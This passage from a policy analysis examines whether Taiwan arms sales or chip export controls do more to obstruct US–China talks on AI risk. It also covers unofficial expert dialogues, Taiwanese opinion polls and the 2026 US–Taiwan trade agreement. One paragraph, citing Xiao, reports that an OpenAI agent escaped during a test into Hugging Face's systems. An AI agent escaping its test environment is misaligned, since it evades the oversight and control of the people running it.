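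Beijing's reactions in autumn 2026 also count against the idea that chip restrictions close channels for dialogue. In October its commerce ministry condemned the order against Chinese AI products and new sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, but in the same statement asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called the limits on remote computing "typical economic coercion", Xinhua reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but said it hoped to resolve the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and discussed AI.

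The Shenzhen meeting was a fairly mild test. Xi was hosting a regional summit that a quarrel with Trump would have spoiled. Beijing also still had time to bargain, because the new rule would take effect only when the government formally published it, and data centres with Chinese customers would then have 90 days to get a licence. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks promised for November.

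Comparing the two causes in 2026 is also difficult because Beijing faced new technology controls while the AI dialogue was under way, but no major new arms sale to Taiwan. It did reportedly threaten to cancel Xi's September visit over such a sale, and there are no reports of a similar threat over chips.

The effects of Taiwan policy and technology controls are also hard to separate in 2025, because Washington was softening on both. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that Trump blocked a US stopover by Taiwan's president, halted arms sales to the island and let Nvidia sell chips to China. In December 2025 the two policies diverged, with a concession on chips and a record arms sale to Taiwan within about ten days of each other. Beijing retaliated over the arms sale despite the chip concession.

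One likely reason for the difference is that Beijing can answer technology controls in kind, as it did in 2025 when it limited rare earth exports. It has no comparable response to an arms sale, because the American weapons makers it punishes sell little in China, so refusing to talk is one of the few protests over Taiwan that Washington is likely to notice.

Technology controls work better as an explanation for how little the talks have produced. In September 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, calls these controls the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China took part anyway, so it evidently does not insist on chip concessions as a condition for talking. But the incident channel that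 followed did not require either side to give up computing power, and neither did the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which MacCarthy and Schonander think each side was willing to follow for its own reasons.

Talks on harder subjects would expose each country's technology to the other. Some Chinese experts worry that joint tests of AI models would let American intelligence collect information on Chinese companies, Geopolitechs reports. Promises without inspection would be safer for the companies, but neither government could easily check that the other was keeping them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that Washington had written alone, according to aisafetychina. These objections would remain even if Washington sold China more chips, because they come from the wider competition over AI.

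Part of the problem is that neither government has had much to offer. In 2024 the Biden administration probably lacked the legal authority to regulate private uses of AI, according to Project Syndicate, so it could offer only voluntary standards for American companies. Two years later the Trump administration assured those companies that government reviews of new models would be strictly voluntary. China's diplomats complained in Geneva about chips and offered no safety proposal that the Americans found useful.

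McGuire adds an older cause, Chinese distrust of arms control. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline. This distrust would probably slow talks on AI limits even without chip controls. Despite it, Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a crisis channel.

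Taiwan therefore better explains why Beijing openly suspends talks, while the contest over technology better explains why the talks that do take place settle little. Weak interest in Washington explains much of the long gap after Geneva. Approving more chip sales might give officials more to discuss, but another visit like Pelosi's could still stop them from meeting. Cancelling the arms package would make such a suspension less likely, but Chinese officials would still have reason to wonder whether American safety proposals were meant to slow China down.

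## The view that AI risk talks can be kept apart from Taiwan

Some specialists in both countries think officials should keep discussing AI dangers whatever their governments do about Taiwan or chips. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the technology scholar R. David Edelman says that American and Chinese experts meet in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, expects progress where both sides see a shared vulnerability. Neither mentions Taiwan, although Hass holds a chair in Taiwan studies. They argue that shared danger can outweigh rivalry in general, but leave open whether it could outweigh a crisis over Taiwan.

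### The shared-danger argument

The case for insulation has four steps:

1. An AI system that fails or falls into the wrong hands in one country can harm the other.
2. Each government knows things that would help the other limit the harm, such as how its companies' models fail or whether a strange event was an accident.
3. Officials are more likely to share this knowledge, and to believe it, if they already talk regularly.
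4. A government that stops talking therefore makes its own people less safe.

Xiao (2026) gives a recent example in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. The danger was real, but the example is weaker support for official talks, because anyone can download an open-source model without Beijing's permission.

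Xiao's other point matters more for Taiwan. She warns that when trust is low, a government may mistake another country's AI failure for an attack and retaliate. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides such a crisis into four phases: a system fails or someone misuses it, the system acts, the act does harm, and the harmed country responds. If the response also relies on AI, it can fail too. Suppose that during Chinese drills around Taiwan, a faulty American cyber-defence system knocked out a Chinese radar network. Chinese commanders already expecting an attack might think it had begun. Beijing would be most tempted to close a working channel at that moment, when the two sides would need it most.

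Xiao also says that both sides should keep official channels open "even in times of crisis". This is about as clear a call to separate the talks from other disputes as any prominent Chinese expert has made, though she does not mention Taiwan and thinks real progress needs some political goodwill. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs, told Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". But Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, blames American efforts to block China's technology for souring the atmosphere. She asks Washington to stop interfering but does not offer to continue the talks if it refuses.

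The last step of the argument is the weakest. In 2022 Beijing cancelled talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, although they protected Chinese crews as well as American ones. Cancelling them was an immediate protest, and the only downside was a higher chance of an accident later. Chinese leaders may even see some value in that danger, since American commanders who fear an accident might stay further from Taiwan. A government will keep AI talks going for its own protection only if it thinks the risks from AI are serious and that talking reduces them.

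The shared-danger argument is stronger now than it was at the Geneva meeting in 2024, because Chinese experts are more convinced of the danger than they used to be. In January 2025 Hass said that his Chinese colleagues had been more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities. By September 2026 Xiao could point to the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai discussing AGI and its safety in public. Xi Jinping had also devoted one of the four parts of a speech that July to AI safety.

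### The unofficial dialogues

Private experts kept discussing AI while their governments refused to meet. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Private foundations paid for it, and the teams met in third countries, or online during the Covid pandemic.

The work continued after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. By February 2023, six months after Beijing cut off the military talks, the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms for a joint glossary and the Americans 42. They had reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to CISS's 2024 interim report. The fourteenth round went ahead in Munich in February 2026, about eight weeks after Washington announced its record arms sale to Taiwan. CISS (2026) reports that more than 40 people took part and that they discussed loss of control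 and misuse by non-state groups.

Several participants explained their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In the early rounds each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos weakened the argument for rushing military AI into use because the other side does not understand the dangers and will cut corners anyway. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war games about accidents that could have happened to either country. When the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams.

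The teams published the glossary in August 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions that their own governments had already published. The glossary does not set shared definitions, but an American official can use it to check what a Chinese counterpart is likely to mean by "autonomous weapons system".

The dialogue may also have helped prepare the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Hass and Colin Kahl, who led the American team, wrote in April 2024 that both teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese officials did not accept this principle in Geneva the next month, but Joe Biden and Xi affirmed it in November. The experts may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but their agreement did not bind anyone there.

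A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), brings together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. They have met five times since October 2023 and issued several joint statements:

- In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines for AI, including systems that copy themselves autonomously or help build weapons of mass destruction. They presented these to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.
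- In Venice that September they called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to support research on independent verification, as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) records.
- In London in 2026 they warned that within a year non-state groups with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

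IDAIS began a month before the Woodside summit, when most of the rupture that followed Pelosi's visit was already over. But it continued through the long gap in official AI talks after Geneva.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that the unofficial dialogues lasted because they never depended on government money or presidential support. Another likely reason is that Beijing would gain little by stopping them, since keeping a few Chinese professors at home would draw little notice in Washington compared with a defence minister refusing a meeting. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would keep sending officials to AI talks after a major arms sale. It does suggest that Beijing wants some contact to continue, since it could easily have stopped a team that included two retired senior colonels.

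Private experts also cannot do what matters most in a crisis, which is to confirm that a military system has failed or promise that their government will hold its fire. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about advanced AI while governments make policy and manage crises. Many participants in these dialogues are not technical experts either. China-US Focus found that most came from foreign policy or the military, and few were scientists or company representatives. Even good work may go unused. China Focus notes that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into the US standards agency's work. Politics also still affects the dialogues, and Xiao admitted in January 2025 that new sanctions made them more difficult.

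### American objections to talking at all

Some Americans would not discuss AI with Beijing even without tensions over Taiwan. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who fears intellectual property theft, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner". The dispute is not purely partisan. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supports the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, is open to them if he can see the details.

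Blumenthal's distrust would be a good reason to reject an agreement that nobody could check, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a warning. If Chinese officials reported that a criminal group was using a stolen model to attack hospitals, for example, American investigators could look for evidence themselves.

The talks could still leak valuable information. Guest and Williams write in *Topics for Track IIs* that participants in unofficial dialogues might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. IAPS, the think tank that published their brief, says that some valuable topics are unlikely to cause either problem. Officials could likewise discuss how to report an accident, for example, without describing how the model works. This would make the talks safer but less informative.

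Beijing might also use the talks to gain time if Washington put off new restrictions to keep them going. Xiao herself proposes that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. So far Washington has not held back much on technology restrictions, and in November 2026 it tightened limits on remote computing while the dialogue was under way. The objection is harder to dismiss on Taiwan, because the White House has, for whatever reason, delayed the $14 billion arms package throughout the revival of the talks.

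Americans who accept that the danger is shared may still expect little from the talks. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". This is a stronger objection to ambitious limits on AI than to warnings and exchanges of information.

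### Whether a useful channel makes a better hostage

If Beijing suspends talks to put pressure on Washington, more useful AI talks could be a more attractive target. Losing an incident channel, for example, would hurt the United States more if American commanders had come to rely on it.

Supporters of keeping the talks separate from Taiwan can reply that Beijing would lose the channel too. It may have more to lose than Washington, because American companies have some of the most advanced models and Chinese experts cannot always examine them. According to Semafor, Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. Official talks might be one of the few ways for Beijing to learn about the dangers of such a model.

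But a threat to suspend the talks can work even if suspension would hurt both sides, as long as the side being threatened fears it more. A president more worried about AI than Donald Trump is would be easier to pressure. Washington could make such threats less tempting by not presenting every meeting as a triumph, but it would then be harder to persuade officials and Congress that the talks are worth having.

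### Which topics are furthest from a Taiwan war

AI talks are hardest to keep apart from Taiwan when they cover military AI, because both armed forces are preparing for a possible war over the island. An American officer who explained how the Pentagon limits its autonomous drones might reveal how it would use them to defend Taiwan. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University calls battlefield AI one of the most intense areas of competition and doubts that either side will make concessions on it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua advises the governments to build on principles they already share and not rush into substantive military talks.

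Verification makes this harder. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl points out that an observer can rarely tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI. To prove that it does not, a country might have to open it to inspection, which would help the other side's spies.

He still thinks some military steps are possible, such as advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and a rule that a human must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. The unofficial war games also suggest that officers could discuss accidents without naming Taiwan. But many peacetime encounters take place near the island, so Beijing could refuse to discuss them for the same reason it cancelled the maritime talks in 2022.

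The table sorts the main topics by how closely they relate to a war over Taiwan. The last column is a judgement, because Beijing has never had to choose which AI topics to keep during a crisis.

| Topic | Connection to a Taiwan war | Could officials keep discussing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Very little | Plausibly |
| Safety testing of civilian models | Little, though companies fear losing secrets | Plausibly |
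| Notices of AI accidents | Little in peacetime, but a great deal in a crisis | Plausibly, if they stick to the facts |
| State cyberattacks on power grids and ports | Either side might attack these in a war | Only in part |
| AI and nuclear weapons | A war could turn nuclear | Broad principles, but probably not details |
| Autonomous weapons and targeting | Both sides would probably use them | Probably not |

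Misuse of AI by non-state groups is the most promising topic. Xiao ranks it first for early cooperation, Edelman says it worries both countries, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named it as the purpose of the talks in May 2026. The two governments can discuss how a terrorist might use AI to make a pathogen without revealing their war plans. Taiwan could still come up if Beijing asked for help against people it regards as separatists.

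Cyberattacks are harder to keep apart from Taiwan. Hass says that AI-amplified cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure, are among the issues that most concern the two sides. Xiao suggests that they identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks. The two governments could share warnings about criminal hackers fairly easily, but a promise not to attack ports or power grids would limit what each military could do in a war over Taiwan. They would find such a promise much harder to agree on, and to keep discussing once a crisis began.

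## Taipei's fear of an understanding reached over its head

Many people in Taiwan fear that Washington will delay weapons or weaken its position on the island's status for the sake of talks with Beijing. This worries them more than the possibility that the dispute over Taiwan will spoil the talks. Washington has negotiated with Beijing about Taiwan's future without Taipei before.

### The precedents from 1971 to 1982

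In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing to arrange Nixon's visit. The United States still had a defence treaty with Taipei, which learned of the trip shortly before Nixon announced it on television. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Taiwan had come up only briefly, but the declassified record shows a long discussion in which he told Premier Zhou Enlai that Washington was not advocating "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan".

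Taipei got little more warning when Washington switched recognition to Beijing. President Jimmy Carter's officials negotiated the switch in secret for months. In December 1978 the American ambassador woke President Chiang Ching-kuo in the middle of the night to tell him, a few hours before Carter announced it publicly.

Chiang fared better in 1982, when he received the Six Assurances a month before Washington and Beijing issued their communiqué on arms sales. But Taiwan had no part in writing the communiqué, which dealt with weapons the island depended on.

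These episodes give Taiwanese officials a reason to wonder what the presidents say in private. The White House's summary of the May 2026 summit left Taiwan out, yet Donald Trump said afterwards that he and Xi Jinping had "talked the whole night" about it, as Rush Doshi notes in *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*. Trump also dismissed the Six Assurances of 1982, saying that was a long time ago.

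### What people in Taiwan said about the 2026 summits

Two days before he reached Beijing in May, Trump was asked whether the United States should still sell arms to Taiwan. He replied that he would "have that discussion with President Xi". After the summit, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, admitted that Trump's remarks had "caused some unnecessary concern". President Lai Ching-te wrote on Facebook that US policy had not changed and that China was the real source of instability. Both men wanted Lai to speak to Trump directly. No Taiwanese leader has spoken directly to a sitting US president since 1979. Trump twice said he would talk to Lai.

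The opposition parties were less worried about Trump's language than about Lai's. Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan Fared during the 2026 Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) collects their statements. Before the summit, Cheng Li-wun, chair of the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, had said that if Trump publicly opposed Taiwan independence, it would "completely align with the KMT's position". The smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) was more critical of Washington. Its chair, Huang Kuo-chang, asked whether bargaining with Beijing over arms broke the Six Assurances, and urged the foreign ministry to ask the Americans.

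In September, Taiwan's foreign ministry condemned Xi's call for Trump to oppose independence and said that only the Taiwanese people could decide their future, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan denounces Xi's comments to Trump as 'distortion of facts'* (2026). Another deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, asked whether concessions on Taiwan would help the United States, which needs the island's chips. Asked about further delay to the arms package, he said guarantees "would be best", but that Taipei could do little more than prepare, communicate and make requests.

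Some scholars were relieved. AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) quotes Wang Hung-jen of National Cheng Kung University as saying "many things we thought would be very bad didn't happen". Focus Taiwan's *Trump-Xi summit leaves Taiwan questions open* (2026) reports that others thought Washington's later actions would show what the summit meant.

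Taiwan attended the November gathering in Shenzhen as a member of the Asia-Pacific economic forum that met there, but it had no place in the meeting between Trump and Xi. Its envoy, the businessman Stan Shih, shook Trump's hand before the group photograph. A deputy head of Taiwan's National Security Council accompanied Shih, a rare trip to China for such a senior official, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

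The Taiwanese statements after these summits were about arms and wording, and contained no objection to the AI talks. Taipei fears what Washington might concede for a friendlier relationship with Beijing, of which the AI talks are one part.

### How far Taiwanese people trust the United States

Trust in Washington was low before Trump went to Beijing. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, found in January that 34 per cent of respondents regarded the United States as a credible country, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help*. In an April survey reported in Brookings' *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?*, only 24 per cent said the United States was a trustworthy ally, a more demanding standard. After the summit, the government-funded Institute for National Defense and Security Research asked what mattered most for the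 island's security, and few respondents chose closer cooperation with the United States, according to Zhang (2026) in *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US*.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia Sinica | 20–26 January | 1,206 | 34 per cent called the United States credible, down from 45 per cent in 2021; 17 per cent said the same of China |
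| Brookings team | 16–22 April | 1,195 | 24 per cent called the United States a trustworthy ally; about 35 per cent thought it likely to help in a Chinese attack and 40 per cent unlikely |
| Institute for National Defense and Security Research | 28–31 May | 1,127 | 44.9 per cent chose self-reliant defence, 29.7 per cent goodwill towards China and 11.8 per cent closer cooperation with the United States |

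The answers depend heavily on party. In the April survey, 45 per cent of supporters of Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) called the United States a trustworthy ally, compared with 8 per cent of KMT supporters and 12 per cent of TPP supporters. Even among DPP supporters, the figure had fallen by about five percentage points a year since July 2024.

It is unclear how many people in Taiwan expect American troops to come. More than half of Academia Sinica's respondents thought the United States would use force to defend Taiwan, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*. But 57 per cent of respondents in a Democracy Foundation poll published in April did not believe it would send troops, according to The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026). The questions differed, so the gap does not necessarily mean that confidence in American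 help fell sharply in three months.

None of these polls can show how the AI talks have affected trust, because the older ones predate the talks and none is reported to have included a question about AI. But they suggest why the arms hold matters politically. In the January survey, 69.5 per cent supported buying American weapons, and Doshi notes that 60 per cent saw arms sales as a sign of US commitment.

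### Four ways Taiwan could pay

An understanding between Washington and Beijing, on AI or on security more broadly, could harm Taiwan in at least four ways. Only one is directly connected to the content of the AI talks.

| Possible cost | Status in early December 2026 | Connection with the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Arms delayed for the sake of a summit | The delay has happened; the motive is disputed | Indirect, through summits that also dealt with AI |
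| US opposition to Taiwan independence | Beijing has proposed it; Washington has not agreed | None known |
| Looser chip controls that help China's forces | Trump loosened controls in 2025; military harm is feared | Private commentators have proposed trading chips for safety |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Feared; no known proposal covers Taiwan's weapons | Direct, if the presidents agreed on military AI in Shenzhen |

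The Global Taiwan Institute suggested a way to test why Trump was holding back the arms package. If he only wanted a smooth summit in May, he should approve it within a month or two. A longer delay would suggest that he was holding out for something from Beijing. Six months later the White House was still holding the package, which favours the second explanation. But the test assumed that the pressure of a summit would soon pass, and Trump had more meetings with Xi to prepare for in September, November and December. He could have delayed the package this long only because he wanted each next meeting to go smoothly.

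The delay hurts Taiwan militarily, even though the weapons would take years to arrive. Many countries want the same air defence missiles, and Doshi warns that some could move ahead of Taiwan in the queue. The delay also hurts politically. In May Taiwan's legislature approved a special defence budget partly to pay for this package. Some in the KMT had objected that Taiwan should set aside money only for arms Washington had already approved. If the package fails, those critics will look right, and the next budget will be harder to pass.

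Beijing's request for new wording on independence predates the 2026 summits. Gan and Jiang report that China privately asked the Trump administration in 2025 to say that it "opposes" independence. Trump has come close to saying this but has not. Chatham House worried in May that his comments could support Beijing's account of the dispute, because he warned against a move to independence without mentioning Chinese pressure on the island. In Shenzhen, where Trump kept to the usual wording, Xi said that Washington must "keep doing the right thing", as translated in ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The word "keep" suggests that Beijing was fairly content with how Trump was treating Taiwan, including the arms hold.

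Trump loosened the chip controls months before the two presidents agreed to the AI dialogue, so the dialogue did not cause the loosening. The risk to Taiwan is that Chinese forces could use the chips to train software that identifies ships or plans strikes. Weak Chinese demand for the chips has kept that risk small so far. A deal that traded chips for cooperation on AI safety could increase it, but such a deal is still only an idea among commentators.

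The most speculative harm to Taiwan would come from limits on autonomous weapons. Taiwan is prioritizing drones, mines and missiles, which are cheap compared with the ships and aircraft they threaten. In a war, Chinese jamming would probably cut the radio links between many drones and their operators, and those drones would be useless unless they could find their own targets. A rule that a person must approve each strike would therefore hurt Taiwan badly, but it would hardly be affected by a rule that a person must choose the area and order the launch.

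Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is too vague to show which kind of rule the presidents had in mind, if they agreed on one at all. Taiwan would not be a party to such a rule, but the United States might refuse to sell it weapons that broke the rule. The rule would also restrict China's drone swarms, and Taiwan could gain from that if Beijing complied, but Taipei would have no say in the wording.

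### The replies

American officials say that US policy on Taiwan has not changed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said so on the day of the Beijing talks in May, and David Perdue, the ambassador to China, repeated it four days later and again in September. Taiwan's government has publicly accepted this. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that a deputy foreign minister said in September that the policy had not changed despite Beijing's efforts. Taipei could not easily say otherwise, since publicly doubting Washington would alarm voters and please Beijing. The declared policy is indeed the same, but the arms hold is a change in practice.

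Taiwan's defence ministry expects arms purchases to proceed as planned, according to ABC News' *Taiwan watching closely as Xi and Trump meet* (2026). The defence minister, Wellington Koo, said Taipei was still discussing individual deals with Washington (*A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*, Wu, 2026). Three more F-16V fighters arrived in early November, after the first two in October, and work on the $11 billion package from December 2025 continues. Taiwan is still waiting for almost $30 billion in earlier orders.

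Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, blames production for the delays. "I don't think this is a political issue," he says in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026), arguing that American factories cannot make enough missiles while the war with Iran is using them up. The shortage explains slow deliveries well, but it does not explain the delay in notifying Congress, because notification uses no missiles. Doshi adds that firm orders would encourage manufacturers to expand.

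A Hoover Institution commentary defends the hold on the arms package. It distinguishes consulting Beijing, which would give China a veto, from bargaining with Beijing, which penalises bad behaviour. On this view, Washington can use an unapproved package as leverage, slowing arms sales if China eases its military pressure on Taiwan and speeding them up if it does not.

If the hold is working as leverage, the pressure should have eased, and by one measure it has. Wu and Lai of the Associated Press cite an open-source count of 5,448 Chinese military flights towards Taiwan in 2025 and 2,401 by 12 November 2026, a pace that would put the 2026 total at about half that of 2025. But in June China's coast guard began patrolling off Taiwan's east coast, and in the autumn Taiwan's security chief reported unannounced drills with more than 100 vessels in waters near Taiwan and Japan. Arthur Wang of Taiwan's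 Central Police University thinks the threat is changing, with China practising more for a blockade. There is also no public sign that Beijing reduced the flights in return for the hold.

Taiwan also benefits if Washington and Beijing have fewer crises, because a war that began with a software error near the island would be fought largely on and around it. An incident channel could help prevent such a war. In a poll of 1,073 people in Taiwan from 22 to 26 May, 85.6 per cent agreed that peace and stability in the strait mattered most, according to *Over 85% in Taiwan support cross-strait peace as top priority* (Lai, 2026).

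Most Taiwanese doubt, however, that friendlier US–China summits will ease China's military pressure. In the defence institute's survey later that month, 20.2 per cent thought US–China relations had improved, up from 7.7 per cent in March. Yet Su (2026) reports in *Public sees no easing in pressure from China* that 79.1 per cent expected the military pressure on Taiwan to stay the same or increase, and only 5.9 per cent expected it to ease. The fall in Chinese military flights suggests that respondents may have been a little too pessimistic, at least about pressure in the air.

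### Why a longer delay could cost more

Writing for the German Marshall Fund, Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk warn that the longer the hold on arms sales lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. This makes sense if the hold has changed what Beijing expects. Chinese leaders used to expect Washington to sell arms despite their protests. If they now believe they have a say in the timing, they will see approval as the withdrawal of a concession.

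Delaying arms for Taiwan to protect the AI talks makes the next meeting safer, but each delay raises the likely damage from ending the hold, which gives the president a reason to delay again. With the AI dialogue and the incident channel, Beijing also has more to suspend than it did in December 2025. If Washington never ends the hold, the harm falls entirely on Taiwan.

Past pauses give this argument only partial support. After the pause of 2007–2008, Washington approved about $6.5 billion in arms in October 2008, and Beijing suspended military exchanges for several months. The pause of 2011–2015 was much longer, but Beijing reacted more mildly when Washington ended it with a $1.83 billion package. Beijing threatened sanctions on the companies involved but kept talking to Washington. A longer pause therefore does not always bring a worse reaction. The 2015 package was small, though, and Barack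 Obama had not called it a negotiating chip. Trump has told Beijing that the weapons are open to bargaining, so approving all $14 billion at once would test Beijing's restraint much more.

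## Whether chips and Taiwan are one dispute

Chinese officials and state media increasingly describe Taiwan and technology controls as parts of one American effort to contain China, with Taipei as a willing helper. If that description is right, Washington could not settle either dispute while ignoring the other, and the two could not be compared as separate obstacles to the AI talks.

### One company in both disputes

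Nvidia and other American companies design the leading AI chips but pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4 per cent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These figures include older and simpler chips. For the most advanced ones, estimates usually put TSMC's share at about 90 per cent.

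The US Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington limit what a Taiwanese factory sells. A company in any country may need a US licence to supply a restricted customer with goods made with American technology, and every advanced chip plant relies on American tools. In May 2020 the first Trump administration applied the rule to chips made for Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese company. Washington then ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

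TSMC's chips can still reach China legally in American products. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, which Washington now lets Chinese companies buy. But those companies cannot have TSMC make equally advanced chips that they design themselves.

Taiwan also has its own export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to a restricted list, which means Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them with strategic goods. American rules already covered the most advanced chips, but the listing also applied to materials and equipment that could help the two companies build plants.

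Taiwan's enforcement has been weak. In June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was not a crime in Taiwan, though officials were considering much stricter controls to stop smuggling (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market. By November, the economics ministry was planning to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026).

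### The 2026 trade deal

Taipei had promised this alignment in a trade deal with Washington. The two sides signed an investment memorandum on 15 January 2026 and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February. Under the memorandum, Taiwanese technology companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026). In return, Washington promised lower tariffs and special treatment for chips. Focus Taiwan reported that a Taiwanese company that builds a chip plant in the United States may import chips duty-free, up to 2.5 times the plant's capacity.

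The text of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, named after the two sides' unofficial representative offices, deals with chips and defence in the same section, "Economic and National Security":

- Taiwan must align its export controls with American ones, stop advanced chips from being diverted to China and a few other countries, and be able to prosecute smugglers.
- Taiwan may not enter science and technology partnerships with the authorities of "countries of concern", especially on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.
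- Washington will work with Taipei to "streamline and enhance defense trade", and Taiwan resolves to spend more than 3 per cent of its GDP on defence.
- Washington will consider how well Taiwan carries out the whole section when it decides on tariff exceptions and other favours.

The agreement is the best documentary evidence for Beijing's view, because Washington put chip controls and Taiwan's defence into one bargain. But that bargain is with Taipei, and it does not show that Washington sells arms to Taiwan to hold back Chinese AI. It also does not commit Washington to supplying any particular weapons. Washington was withholding the $14 billion arms package when it signed the agreement and still was nine months later.

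Oddly, Washington agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing three months after it had Taipei promise to avoid AI partnerships with the Chinese authorities. A simple warning about an accident might not count as a partnership, but Taipei would probably want American approval before setting up a regular exchange on AI safety.

The agreement takes effect only after Taiwan's legislature approves it, and President Lai Ching-te's party, the DPP, has no majority there. The deal has also not ended Taiwan's worries about tariffs. In July Washington imposed a new 10 per cent tariff on Taiwanese goods under another law, according to *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし＝行政院副院長* (フォーカス台湾, 2026). *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告 政院：有新進度將說明* (應, 2026) reports that when more tariffs seemed possible in November, the opposition parties urged caution, while DPP legislators replied that the deal had fixed the rate at 15 per cent.

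### What Chinese officials and commentators say

Beijing condemned the January memorandum a day before Washington announced it, calling it "an economic plunder" of Taiwan, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). Since then the Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body in Beijing that handles policy towards the island, has returned to the subject at its press briefings:

- On 8 July its spokesperson Chen Binhua said the DPP was using TSMC's American investment as a "token of allegiance" while it pursued independence with American help, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026).
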